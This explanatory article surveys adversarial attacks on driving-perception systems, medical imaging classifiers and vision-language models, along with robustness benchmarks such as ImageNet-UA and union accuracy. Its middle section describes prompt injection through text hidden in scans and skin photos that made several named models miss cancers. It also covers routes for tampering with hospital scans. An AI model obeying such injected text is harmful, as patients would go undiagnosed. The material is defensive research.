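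The effect varied widely between cameras. Compared with steady light of the same measured brightness, the pulses darkened half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro by at least 80 percent, while several other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures. Images from a camera not using HDR also darkened at times, though rarely as much, so HDR's merging of exposures may not explain the whole effect.

For a test closer to driving, Domeke and colleagues used a comma 3X, an add-on device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked, with a 2-watt lamp 3 m in front of the camera. In 23 percent of frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. A pedestrian became brighter, with glare nearby. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object was in the way, but under attack it displayed neither. The researchers did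 not observe OpenPilot's internal decisions, and because the car was parked, they could not determine whether it would have hit the cone.

Their simulations suggest the attack would be difficult to use on a moving car. Even with a 12-watt lamp, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, which a car travelling at 30 mph covers in three quarters of a second. In simulated daylight, brightness changed by less than about 8 percent at any distance. An attacker would do best at night, perhaps with a lamp on the vehicle in front.

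Companies such as Zoox and Nuro have added thermal cameras to their vehicles to detect people in darkness and fog. In *The Heat is On* (NDSS, February 2026), Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues attacked thermal cameras with commercially available heat lamps. Drivers cannot see the lamps' radiation, and an attacker could place a lamp beside the road or on the back of a vehicle. The attacker needs some knowledge of the camera, which data sheets or tests on a similar model can provide, but no access to the car.

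A thermal camera fits the temperatures in a scene into a limited range of brightness. A hot lamp can take up so much of that range that a pedestrian fades from the image. Heat can also disturb the camera's regular recalibration, so that a false obstacle appears minutes after the attack has ended. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, research detection models missed up to 100 percent of pedestrians, and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91 percent of the time. Average precision fell by 45 percent even in models that combined thermal images with those from an ordinary camera.

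An attacker who can touch the car can interfere with its sensors more directly. In *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, Laskov (2026) describes an attack that researchers from Munich presented at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. The attacker sticks a particular kind of tape over a camera or a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Both sensors are on the outside of the car, and Laskov suspects that few owners check them for tape. He gives no success rate and does not say whether the researchers tested a whole vehicle.

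### Why a fooled sensor need not cause a crash

Most of these experiments ended with a symbol on a screen, a wrong distance or a missed detection. Such an error can cause a crash only if it changes how the car steers or brakes at a moment when that matters. Researchers can study this in closed-loop tests, where the car's movements determine what its sensors receive next and errors can build up.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked only the cameras of two research driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the driving simulator CARLA. One attack imitated sound waves that blur the picture by disturbing the camera's stabiliser. Another imitated electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips to the picture. A third made small pixel changes that cause false detections, and an attacker would need access to the digital images to make them. None of the three attacks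 required access to the driving system's model.

The simulator scores each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for every mistake. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting another vehicle by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. A car that completes the route but hits two vehicles therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

Transfuser scored 100 without an attack, 0.13 when the blur affected every frame, and 36 when it affected only every eleventh frame, or about two frames a second. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack, 1.5 under continuous blur, and 70 under intermittent blur.

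The other attacks had less predictable effects. Under electromagnetic interference, the systems still achieved perfect scores in 5 of 18 settings, and stronger interference did not always do more harm. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the strips happen to cover something important. Chance may also have affected the scores considerably, because they all come from a single 1,130 m route.

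Interfuser generally lost less performance under attack than Transfuser, which the researchers attribute to a safety controller that restricts Interfuser's actions. These restrictions also made it drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, and even without an attack it ran out of time after 74 percent of the route.

A car may also have other sensors the attacker has not affected. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on cameras alone had limited effect on vehicles with several kinds of sensor. But Domeke and colleagues point out that radar and LiDAR may not provide the content of a sign or the state of a traffic light. A car that has lost its camera image might still avoid a pedestrian but fail to stop at a red light.

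Extra sensors help less when the attacker controls the one the vehicle relies on most. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes tests on a deployed tactical autonomous vehicle with unmodified production software. The attacker activated malware inside its LiDAR with a signal from about 100 feet away. Cutting off the LiDAR data caused an emergency stop, and false obstacles made the vehicle swerve and abandon its mission. When the malware hid a real obstacle, the vehicle hit it, even though its cameras were working normally. This attack had the most serious result of any described here, but it required the most access, since someone first had to get malware into the sensor.

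### Demonstrations and incidents

Researchers carried out all of these attacks to find weaknesses. In July 2023, however, activists in San Francisco who opposed the spread of robotaxis began disabling Waymo and Cruise cars in commercial service by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A car with a cone on its bonnet stayed where it was until someone dealt with the cone. The method required no machine learning, only a cone and a few seconds beside a stationary car.

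The protesters deliberately put the cars out of service by triggering a safety response. A car that cannot interpret its surroundings should usually stop, so anyone who can disrupt its perception can use it to block a street. Developers could make cars less likely to stop, but those cars might then keep driving when something is wrong. Emergency braking involves the same tradeoff, because braking for a false alarm can endanger the vehicles behind.

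A 2023 search by Apruzzese and colleagues found no case of anyone maliciously fooling a car's image recognition on a public road, but investigators could easily mistake such an attack for a malfunction. A projected pattern disappears when the attacker switches off the projector, and a false obstacle in a thermal image can appear after the attacker has left. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* describes the emergency stop in its own tests as indistinguishable from a harmless fault.

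## What have attackers been able to do to medical imaging AI?

To alter a scan, an attacker has to break into a hospital's computers, already work there, or intercept the scan before it arrives.

### How a scan reaches the radiologist

A technician runs a CT scanner from a workstation, which sends the images over the hospital's network to an archive called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). A radiologist retrieves them from there. An AI model may analyse them along the way. The files use a standard format called DICOM, which stores text about the patient and the scan alongside the image.

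*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler et al., 2019) maps this route and the places where someone could interfere with it. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber et al., 2025) adds clinics that send scans to the hospital and outside companies that run AI models for it.

| Where the scan is | Who could alter it | Scans within reach |
|---|---|---|
| An outside clinic, or a disc on its way from one | Clinic staff, the patient, or anyone else who handles the disc | Scans from that clinic |
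| The scanner's workstation | An insider, or an intruder posing as a service engineer | Scans from that scanner |
| The network between scanner and archive | Someone who attaches a device to it | Scans that pass through it |
| The archive | A hacker, or an employee with the right password | Every stored scan |
| The connection to an outside company's AI model | Someone who intercepts the data, or plants a malicious browser extension | Scans sent to that model |
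| The radiologist's computer | Someone who infects it with malware | Scans that the radiologist opens |

Mirsky and colleagues tested one of these points with a hospital's permission. They entered the radiology department at night, when cleaners had opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between a CT scanner and the archive. The computer intercepted an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 members of staff. They found that hospitals often left this traffic unencrypted, partly because old equipment couldn't handle encryption and partly because staff thought a network without a direct internet connection didn't need it. A quick search also found 842 archive servers at other hospitals and clinics that anyone could reach over the internet. These findings date from 2019, and a test of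 one hospital's network is weak evidence of how well others protect theirs today.

### Who would want to alter a scan?

Some of the most plausible attackers already have legitimate access. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that doctors, insurers and drug companies could make money by influencing an algorithm's output for an image. Fraud is already common in American medicine, and one estimate they cite put its cost as high as $272 billion in 2011.

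Finlayson and colleagues start their argument with the way US insurers pay for care. Many doctors earn more when they perform more procedures, so insurers demand evidence that a procedure was necessary. If insurers start using an AI model to confirm the diagnosis, a doctor who can change the model's output can also change the payment. They give the example of a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer could try to prevent such fraud by running every photograph of a mole through a melanoma classifier, but a dishonest dermatologist could then alter the photographs until the classifier labeled them as melanoma.

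The dermatologist could more simply submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. But an insurer could catch this by comparing each new image with the patient's earlier ones, because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The dermatologist would then have a reason to use an adversarial attack, since a small change to the patient's own image would leave the identifying features in place and pass the check.

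Other insiders have different motives. A drug company could alter scans taken after treatment so that an algorithm measures smaller tumours. An insurer could alter images of mild eye disease to avoid paying for surgery. Mirsky and colleagues also describe patients who fake an injury to claim on their own insurance, and outsiders who want to frighten a political candidate out of an election or hold a hospital's scans to ransom.

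The insurance and drug-trial examples assume that insurers and regulators rely on algorithms, which was largely a prediction in 2018. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, wrote that many insurers were beginning to require images and text as proof of a claim. They also found that doctors were already adjusting what they submitted. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the specific diseases that make up "metabolic syndrome", such as high blood pressure, because insurers would probably reject a claim for the syndrome itself.

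That advice didn't ask doctors to lie, and it may have helped patients get care. An attack on an image classifier could be just as ambiguous. Rotating a photograph to a particular angle can change a classifier's answer, and a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. A hospital or insurer that expects only criminal hackers would overlook a doctor who does this to help a patient.

### Pixel changes and patches

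To test such attacks, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on leading systems. On unaltered images, the classifiers detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs with 91.0 percent accuracy, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with 94.9 percent, and melanoma in skin photographs with 87.6 percent. An attacker with full access to the models could reduce all three accuracies to zero with changes that people could not see.

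An attacker without that access did less damage, but still a lot. The researchers computed pixel changes on separately trained models and applied them to images given to the targets. Accuracy fell to 0.01 percent on retinal photographs, 15.1 percent on chest X-rays and 37.9 percent on skin photographs. The separate models had the same architecture as the targets, which made the attack easier. Real attackers might have had the same advantage, because developers built most successful medical classifiers of the time by adapting one of a few publicly available models.

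The researchers also designed visible patches that work on almost any image. Patches built without access to the target models still cut accuracy below 10 percent on all three tasks. When the researchers instead pasted in pieces of real images that the classifier had confidently assigned to the wrong class, accuracy stayed between 67.5 and 92.1 percent. An ophthalmologist could stick an adversarial patch on a camera's lens so that it appeared in every photograph, without altering any image files.

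Newer classifiers can still fail completely. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) tested a model that detects malaria in images of blood cells and is small enough to run on a portable device. Its accuracy was 97.9 percent on ordinary images, 81 percent when the attacker had to develop the image changes on another model, and zero when the attacker had full access to the model and could refine the changes over many steps. The model resisted a weaker attack that calculates its changes in a single step, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought it robust. A health programme that distributes its model on portable devices may struggle to keep the model's internals secret.

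### Altered tissue

Invisible pixel changes fool only the classifier, because a radiologist who looks at the scan still sees the tumour. An attacker who wants to fool the radiologist too has to change what the scan appears to show.

Mirsky and colleagues trained one image generator to add lung tumours to CT scans and another to remove them, using 888 publicly available scans. Training each generator took 26 hours on a single graphics card. They then gave three radiologists 70 altered scans and 30 unaltered ones. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99 percent of the patients with added tumours and found no cancer in 94 percent of those whose tumours had been removed. After learning of the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60 percent of the added tumours and 87 percent of the removals. The warning may have helped less with removals because they leave only normal-looking tissue to examine. A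 leading AI model for lung cancer screening misdiagnosed every altered scan.

In a 2021 study, Zhou and colleagues used generated tissue to add cancers to mammograms or remove them, fooling a classifier on 251 of 363 images (69.1 percent). Removing cancers worked more reliably than adding them, which fooled the classifier on 209 of 319 healthy images. Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether each of 436 mammograms, half of them altered, was real. They knew that some might be fake, which a radiologist in a clinic would have little reason to suspect. They spotted between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes, and the most experienced radiologist spotted the fewest.

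The researchers then showed the radiologists 100 real mammograms beside their altered versions and tested them again on new images. Two radiologists became better at spotting fakes, two stayed about the same, and one got worse, with a detection rate that fell from 44 to 27 percent. One of the two who improved also became more suspicious of genuine images and correctly recognised 49 percent of them, down from 65 percent.

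False alarms like these would be a serious problem in practice because altered scans are presumably very rare. The radiologist who spotted 71 percent of the fakes also mistook 6 percent of the real mammograms for fakes. In 10,000 scans with one altered, a radiologist with those error rates would raise about 600 false alarms and still have a 29 percent chance of missing the altered scan, which makes radiologists a weak check against tampering.

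These attacks fall outside a threat model that allows only small pixel changes. The CT generator redraws a cube of 4,096 points, while a whole scan can contain more than 157 million. Only a tiny share of the points change, but the largest change at any point is big, because a tumour is much denser than the air-filled lung around it. Enlarging N(x) would not solve the problem, because once the attacker has removed a tumour from the image, even a classifier as good as the best radiologist would classify the patient as healthy.

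The hospital then needs to know whether the file is the one the scanner produced. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest calculating a digital fingerprint, or hash, when the scanner captures the image. Any later change to the file would give a different fingerprint. This would expose both altered tissue and pixel changes without anyone predicting the attack. It would not expose a patch on the lens, because the patch is there before the camera takes the picture. A hospital that receives a disc from another clinic would also need a trustworthy copy of the fingerprint from that clinic.

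### Words in the image

An attacker can also try to change a vision-language model's diagnosis by adding instructions to a medical image or to the written prompt, a technique called prompt injection. Clusmann and colleagues made 594 such attempts on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and included CT scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. The injected text was an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

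GPT-4o missed 22 percent of the cancers without an attack and 89 percent with one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest miss rate under attack, but its rate still rose from 17 to 57 percent. Text that was tiny or almost the same colour as its background worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, though faint text was less effective on the two Claude models. Every image showed a cancer, so the study could measure missed cancers but not false alarms.

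Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested whether false text added to surgical video could cause both false positives and false negatives. They used 100 video clips and eight tasks, such as detecting bleeding and finding a sponge left inside the patient. In an operating room, an attacker could add the text between the camera and the model. When the text stayed on screen throughout, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 0.65 to 0.24. When the text appeared only briefly, Gemini's accuracy stayed above 0.70, but o4-mini-high's still fell to 0.44 or lower.

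False text could mislead a model even when it looked like ordinary information from the surgical equipment. On ten clips that showed bleeding, such text lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80 percent to 50 percent, as much as a conspicuous caption denying the bleeding did. A false caption could also make a model detect bleeding where there was none. On ten clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70 percent to 3 percent. These samples are small, but the largest effects are too big to be chance.

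Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) describes tests of three newer ones, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, in April 2026. The researchers took 52 skin images, half melanomas and half harmless moles, and added one wrong word to each: "benign" for a melanoma or "malign" for a mole. Accuracy fell from 58–62 percent to 0–1.9 percent. The word worked equally well in a corner of the image or hidden in the text stored with the file. The hidden text matters for hospitals because DICOM files also carry text that a radiologist may never look at.

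Two common ways of checking an AI model's answer also failed. The models' reported confidence stayed about the same or rose, and repeating the question produced the same wrong answer in 98 to 100 percent of cases, even though repeated answers had often contradicted each other on unaltered images.

The study describes its attack as a worst case because the attacker has to know the true diagnosis to choose the wrong word. But the models followed the word almost every time, so someone who wanted cancers to go undetected could write "benign" on every image without knowing the diagnoses. A more serious limitation is that the models were poor at the task even without an attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas, and no clinic should have relied on it for this purpose. The models were also the ordinary consumer versions, with no instructions to distrust text in the image.

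Defensive instructions may only partly protect models against text inserted into medical images. *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 600 brain MRI studies. When a false radiology report was visible in the image, all ten models reported a tumour in every tumour-free case. Text that people could not see raised the median false-alarm rate from about 41 to 84 percent, and adding defensive instructions lowered that rate only to 67 percent.

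Medical training might help a model resist these attacks. *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (Shiroshima and Takemoto, 2025) compared Google's medical model MedGemma with three general-purpose models on 18 cancer cases. The attacks were prompt injection and pixel changes computed on other models. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Model | Prompt injection | Transferred pixel changes |
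|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

MedGemma resisted prompt injection best, but two of the general-purpose models, led by Claude 4 Sonnet, resisted pixel changes better. Attackers with full access to MedGemma succeeded with pixel changes more than 80 percent of the time. Eighteen cases are too few to settle which model is safest, but a hospital that tested only one kind of attack would choose a different model depending on which attack it expected.

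### Why not alter the report instead?

Anyone who can alter a scan could perhaps also alter the radiologist's report, which is only text and determines what happens to the patient. An attacker who controls the hospital's whole network might well prefer to change the report. The argument that attackers would choose the report over the scan is much weaker for those with narrower access or different aims.

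In the insurance cases, the dishonest doctor already writes the report. The insurer doesn't trust the report and asks for the image, so the doctor has to alter the image. Scans from outside the hospital are another exception. Clusmann and colleagues point out that these often arrive on an unprotected disc or through another organisation's server. Someone can alter a scan at that stage without access to the hospital that will write the report.

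An altered scan is also easier to explain away than an altered report. If the report mentions no tumour but the scan shows one, any doctor who opens the scan can see the contradiction. If the attacker removes the tumour from the scan, the radiologist will honestly report what the scan shows, and the two will match. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues add that experts often disagree about borderline cases, so an attacker who alters only those would be very hard to catch. An attacker could also pass off added text as accidental, because stray text can mislead a model with no attacker involved. According to heise online's *AI in medicine*, researchers in Mainz and Dresden found that handwritten labels and watermarks, which are common on microscope slides, can influence a model's diagnosis.

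Scale is a less convincing reason to alter scans rather than reports. Mirsky and colleagues showed that malware could alter scans automatically, each within milliseconds, but malware could also rewrite thousands of reports. Altering scans does cause more lasting damage, because a radiologist can write a lost report again from an intact scan, whereas a hospital with no clean copy of a scan has to call the patient back. An attacker who broke into a company that analyses scans for many hospitals could also reach all their images without access to any of their reports.

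None of the studies described here reports a real case of someone altering a patient's scan to mislead an AI model. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. At the European Congress of Radiology in 2026, speakers still had to rely on research demonstrations. *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, by Behrends, reports that the real attack they described was ransomware. It entered Ireland's health service in March 2021 when someone opened a phishing email, and it shut down computer systems across the country. Normal service took months to return.

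One speaker, the radiologist Renato Cuocolo, warned that criminals could combine the two methods by corrupting a small share of a hospital's files instead of encrypting all of them. The hospital would then not know which records to trust. The criminals would have to announce the attack to collect a ransom, but a doctor or drug company that altered scans for profit would try to keep it secret. The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence that this kind of extortion hasn't happened than that fraud hasn't.

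## How well do defences hold against attacks they were not built for?

Many of the attacks on cars and scans described so far fall outside the ℓp ball, but developers who use adversarial training mostly train against attacks inside it. An unforeseen attack is one that a defence was not designed or trained to resist. The simplest case is a familiar pixel attack that is larger than expected. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained copies of one classifier on CIFAR-10, each against ℓ∞ changes of a different size, and tested every copy at every size. The table shows the percentage of images that four of the copies classified correctly.

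| Size of change in training | No attack | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

If a developer prepared a model for attacks of size 1/255 and the attacker used 8/255, the model would be less than half as accurate as one prepared for 8/255. Preparing for 8/255 also protects against smaller attacks, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by nine percentage points compared with preparing for 1/255.

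### How ImageNet-UA works

A developer can also be wrong about the type of change, and the benchmark ImageNet-UA tests how defences perform in that case. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, and a 2023 revision by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt it around eight core attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

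One attack warps the image, one adds snowflakes, one makes parts of the image blocky, and one alters the compressed data in a JPEG file. Three others cover the image with wood grain, coloured polygons or a noise pattern, and the last imitates the shifted colours of a corrupted file.

Each attack has adjustable settings, written δ. In the snow attack, for example, they control the brightness of individual flakes. The benchmark limits the settings instead of the pixel values, so the perturbation set for attack A is

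N(x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖p ≤ ε }

The attacker has full access to the model and uses gradients to find the settings that mislead it most. Defenders may not train on any of the eight attacks, and may not block the attacker from calculating gradients. The final score, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), is the model's mean accuracy over the eight:

UA2 = [ accuracy under attack 1 + … + accuracy under attack 8 ] / 8

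Kaufmann and colleagues checked that people could still recognise what the attacked images showed. People labelled 91.2 percent of these images correctly, compared with 95.4 percent of unaltered ones. They did worst on the attack that imitates a corrupted file, labelling 80.2 percent correctly.

### The 2023 results

The table shows the accuracy of five models in percent. ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier. ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2 are newer models developed without adversarial training.

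| Model | No attack | ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Training ResNet-50 against ℓ∞ attacks gave it some protection against the other eight attacks, but much less than against ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy under the polygon attack was 0.7 percent. Training against ℓ2 attacks instead gave a lower ℓ∞ score but a higher score on unforeseen attacks (UA2), so a developer who chose between the two models by ℓ∞ score would pick the one less robust to unforeseen attacks.

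DINOv2 had the highest UA2 of these models, but its ℓ∞ score overstates its robustness. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the ℓ∞ test with AutoAttack, a stronger search for adversarial examples, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 15.3 percent to zero, while the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9 to 33.8 percent. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports a similar pattern for DINO, an earlier model in the same family, which kept about 25 percent accuracy under some pixel attacks but less than 1 percent under several stronger ones. The eight unforeseen attacks use the same basic search that missed DINOv2's weaknesses, so its UA2 may also be too high. (Another table in Kaufmann and colleagues' paper lists DINOv2's two scores as 27.7 and 27.2, but its results on the eight attacks average 27.7.) All these scores are three years old, and newer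 models may do better.

Training a model against larger changes of the expected kind can reduce its robustness to other attacks. Kang and colleagues scored models on a scale where 100 means doing as well as models trained against the attack being tested. When they doubled the size of the ℓ∞ changes used in training from 8/255 to 16/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 82.6 to 89.1, but the average score against six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.2 to 37.5. Doubling the size again lowered that average to 31.8.

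Adversarial training can be a disadvantage if the attacker does not use gradients. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran their eight attacks without optimising the settings, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 55.2 percent accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one 40.6 percent. Much of this difference may come from the trained model's lower accuracy on unaltered images. A carmaker who expects vandals with spray paint might still be better off with the ordinary model.

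### Average accuracy and union accuracy

UA2 is an average, so it can hide how much an attacker gains by choosing between attacks. Union accuracy measures this by counting only the images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a list.

Suppose a sign reader is tested on ten signs under three attacks. It misreads signs 1 to 3 when they have stickers on them, signs 4 to 7 under projected light, and signs 8 and 9 when they carry a printed pattern. Its accuracy is 70, 60 and 80 percent, an average of 70 percent. But its union accuracy, the share of signs it reads correctly under all three attacks, is 10 percent, because it does so only for sign 10. If stickers had instead caused errors on signs 1 to 3, light on signs 1 to 4, and the pattern on signs 1 and 2, the average would still be 70 percent, but union accuracy would be 60 percent.

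In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 model that had plain adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks only. It correctly classified 91.17 percent of unaltered images, 69.7 percent under ℓ2 attack and 2.08 percent under spatial warping, which shifts pixels slightly. The paper mainly studies a training penalty that improves robustness to unforeseen attacks and ways to update a model when new attacks appear.

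They also took a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks and tested it on twelve attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial warping, a colour change, and the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA. Its average accuracy was 48.66 percent, but it classified only 1.31 percent of images correctly under all twelve.

The average describes an attacker who picks one of the twelve attacks at random, without knowing how well each works. An attacker who finds the most effective one, spatial warping, and uses it on every image would reduce accuracy to 6.34 percent. Malware that makes the same kind of change to every scan could work this way. An attacker who can try all twelve on each image would reduce accuracy to 1.31 percent, which is the model's union accuracy. Union accuracy is the appropriate measure for a hospital concerned about an insider who can see the classifier's score and keep trying until it drops, because that attacker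 is close to this last case.

Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under the worst single attack, and it is usually lower because some images that survive one attack fail under another. If an image's chance of surviving each of the twelve attacks were independent of the others, union accuracy would be the product of the twelve accuracies, about 0.003 percent. The real figure is several hundred times higher, which suggests that a few images are hard to attack by any of these methods. Evaluators cannot calculate union accuracy from the separate scores, so they have to record which images survive each attack.

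### Worse than random guessing

*RobustBench* (2020) collected more than 80 robust models and ranks defences against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a leaderboard for a wider range of attacks. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. None of the models had been trained on the full range.

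Some of the 180 attacks are much harder to resist than others, so the leaderboard compares each model with one trained specifically against the attack in question:

score = 100 × accuracy of the tested model / accuracy of the specially trained model

The best average score was 67.76. The leaderboard also ranks models by their score on the attack that lowers their accuracy most, and the best result there was 3.30. Even that model classified at most 3.3 percent of images correctly under one of the attacks. All 16 models therefore did worse in their worst case than random guessing, which would get 10 percent on CIFAR-10's ten classes because an attacker cannot predict a random guess and steer it towards the wrong answer. The comparison with specially trained models shows that the low scores are not due to attacks that no model could resist.

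Changes that raised the average score often failed to raise the worst-case score. Adding a million artificial training images, for example, left the worst-case score about the same, and longer training lowered it because the model became more vulnerable to one of the warping attacks. The model with the best worst-case score classified only 72.47 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.87 percent for the model with the best average score.

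### Training on two attacks at once

Training against every known attack may not raise union accuracy, because improving robustness to one attack can reduce robustness to another. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared defences that had trained on both pixel and colour attacks, using CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. One defence kept 25.5 percent accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack but only 2.9 percent under a colour attack. Another kept 4.7 percent under the ℓ∞ attack and 30.3 percent under the colour attack. The paper's own method was more balanced, with 13.6 percent under the ℓ∞ attack and 37.4 percent under the colour attack, but its ℓ∞ result was still well below the first defence's. These results show that the difficulty remains even when the developer has guessed the attacks correctly.

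Xie and colleagues explain the conflict with the model's gradient, g, which shows how much the loss changes when each pixel changes. A model has to respond to the features that distinguish one class from another. If u is the direction of those features, this means that g must have at least some minimum response C along u. The best protection against small pixel changes is the shortest g that meets this requirement. Protection against colour changes requires g to have no component in the directions that represent colour. If u lies partly in those directions, the model has to rely more heavily on everything else, which makes g longer. With ℓ2 distance, the minimum lengths are

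without the colour requirement: C / (length of u)

with the colour requirement: C / (distance from u to the colour directions)

Suppose there are only two directions, the first being colour, and u = (3, 4). Its length is 5 and its distance from the colour direction is 4. The shortest possible gradient is therefore C/5 without the colour requirement and C/4 with it, so the requirement could let a small pixel change raise the loss by 25 percent more. This argument holds only for very small changes, and real colour attacks can be large, but it fits the pattern in the results.

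### How the list of attacks affects the score

All of these tests assume a list of attacks instead of a single one. Adding an attack to the list can only lower union accuracy or leave it unchanged, so the 1.31 percent is an upper limit on union accuracy against an attacker who also knows a thirteenth method. Average accuracy can rise or fall when an attack is added. For the ℓ∞-trained model in Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues' test, the average would be 67.1 percent over the four easiest attacks alone and 25.8 percent over the four hardest.

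Even a correct guess about the general type of attack may not be enough. Two of the twelve attacks warp the image, and the same model kept 51.0 percent accuracy under the smoother warping and 6.34 percent under the other. The strength of the attack also matters. Kang and colleagues found that a model trained against ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist warping when the distortions were small, but failed when they were larger.

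The tiny CIFAR-10 pictures and everyday ImageNet photographs are also unlike the images in a car or hospital. Every attack in these tests alters an image file, so the results do not cover a lamp aimed at a camera or a false instruction on a billboard. Sticker attacks succeeded far less often on production cars than on research models, which is a reason not to apply academic scores directly to a vehicle.

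Developers of medical AI can still use the distinction between average and union accuracy. In Shiroshima and Takemoto's test, prompt injection and transferred pixel changes succeeded against MedGemma 38 and 37 percent of the time. If both rates cover the same cases, an attacker able to use either method would succeed on 38 to 75 percent of them, depending on how often both methods work on the same case. For Claude 4 Sonnet, with rates of 48 and 6 percent, the range is 48 to 54 percent. The separate rates are therefore not enough to determine which model would better resist such an attacker.

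## Can training produce robustness to attacks nobody has named?

Developers cannot generate training examples of an attack that nobody has thought of. They can only hope that training on known attacks makes a model less sensitive in general, so that it resists other attacks too. The ℓ∞-trained models showed a little of this protection on ImageNet-UA. Researchers have since tried to work out when to expect it and how to increase it.

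### When the attacker has more options than expected

Dai and colleagues define the problem using a source threat model S, which the developers prepare for, and a target threat model T, which describes what the attacker can do. The attacker is foreseen if T(x) lies inside S(x) for every input x, and unforeseen if T is a strict superset of S, so that the attacker can submit everything the developers prepared for and more. For example, S might allow changes of up to 4/255 to a mammogram, while T allows those changes and warping.

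Many researchers use the word more loosely for any attack left out of training. The stricter definition suits security better, because an attacker who has learned to warp an image can usually still change its pixels. Dai and colleagues therefore test a model on the union of the old attack and the new one.

Developers can measure the average loss under S on a finite sample of images, written L̂_S(f). They want to know L_T(f), the loss under T over all the images the model will meet. The difference has two parts:

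L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [ L_T(f) − L_S(f) ] + [ L_S(f) − L̂_S(f) ]

Suppose a hospital measures a loss of 0.27 on its sample of scans. The loss over all patients is 0.30, and it rises to 0.50 when the attacker can also warp the scans. The sampling gap is 0.03 and the threat-model gap is 0.20. Testing more scans can shrink the sampling gap but not the threat-model gap.

### A limit on the extra loss

To put a limit on the threat-model gap, Dai and colleagues split the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns those numbers into an answer. They define the variation of h as

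V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

The variation is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over all images.

The limit also uses Lipschitz constants. A function with a Lipschitz constant of 2 can at most double the distance between two inputs. If the loss has the constant ρ and the classifier has the constant σ, then

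L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

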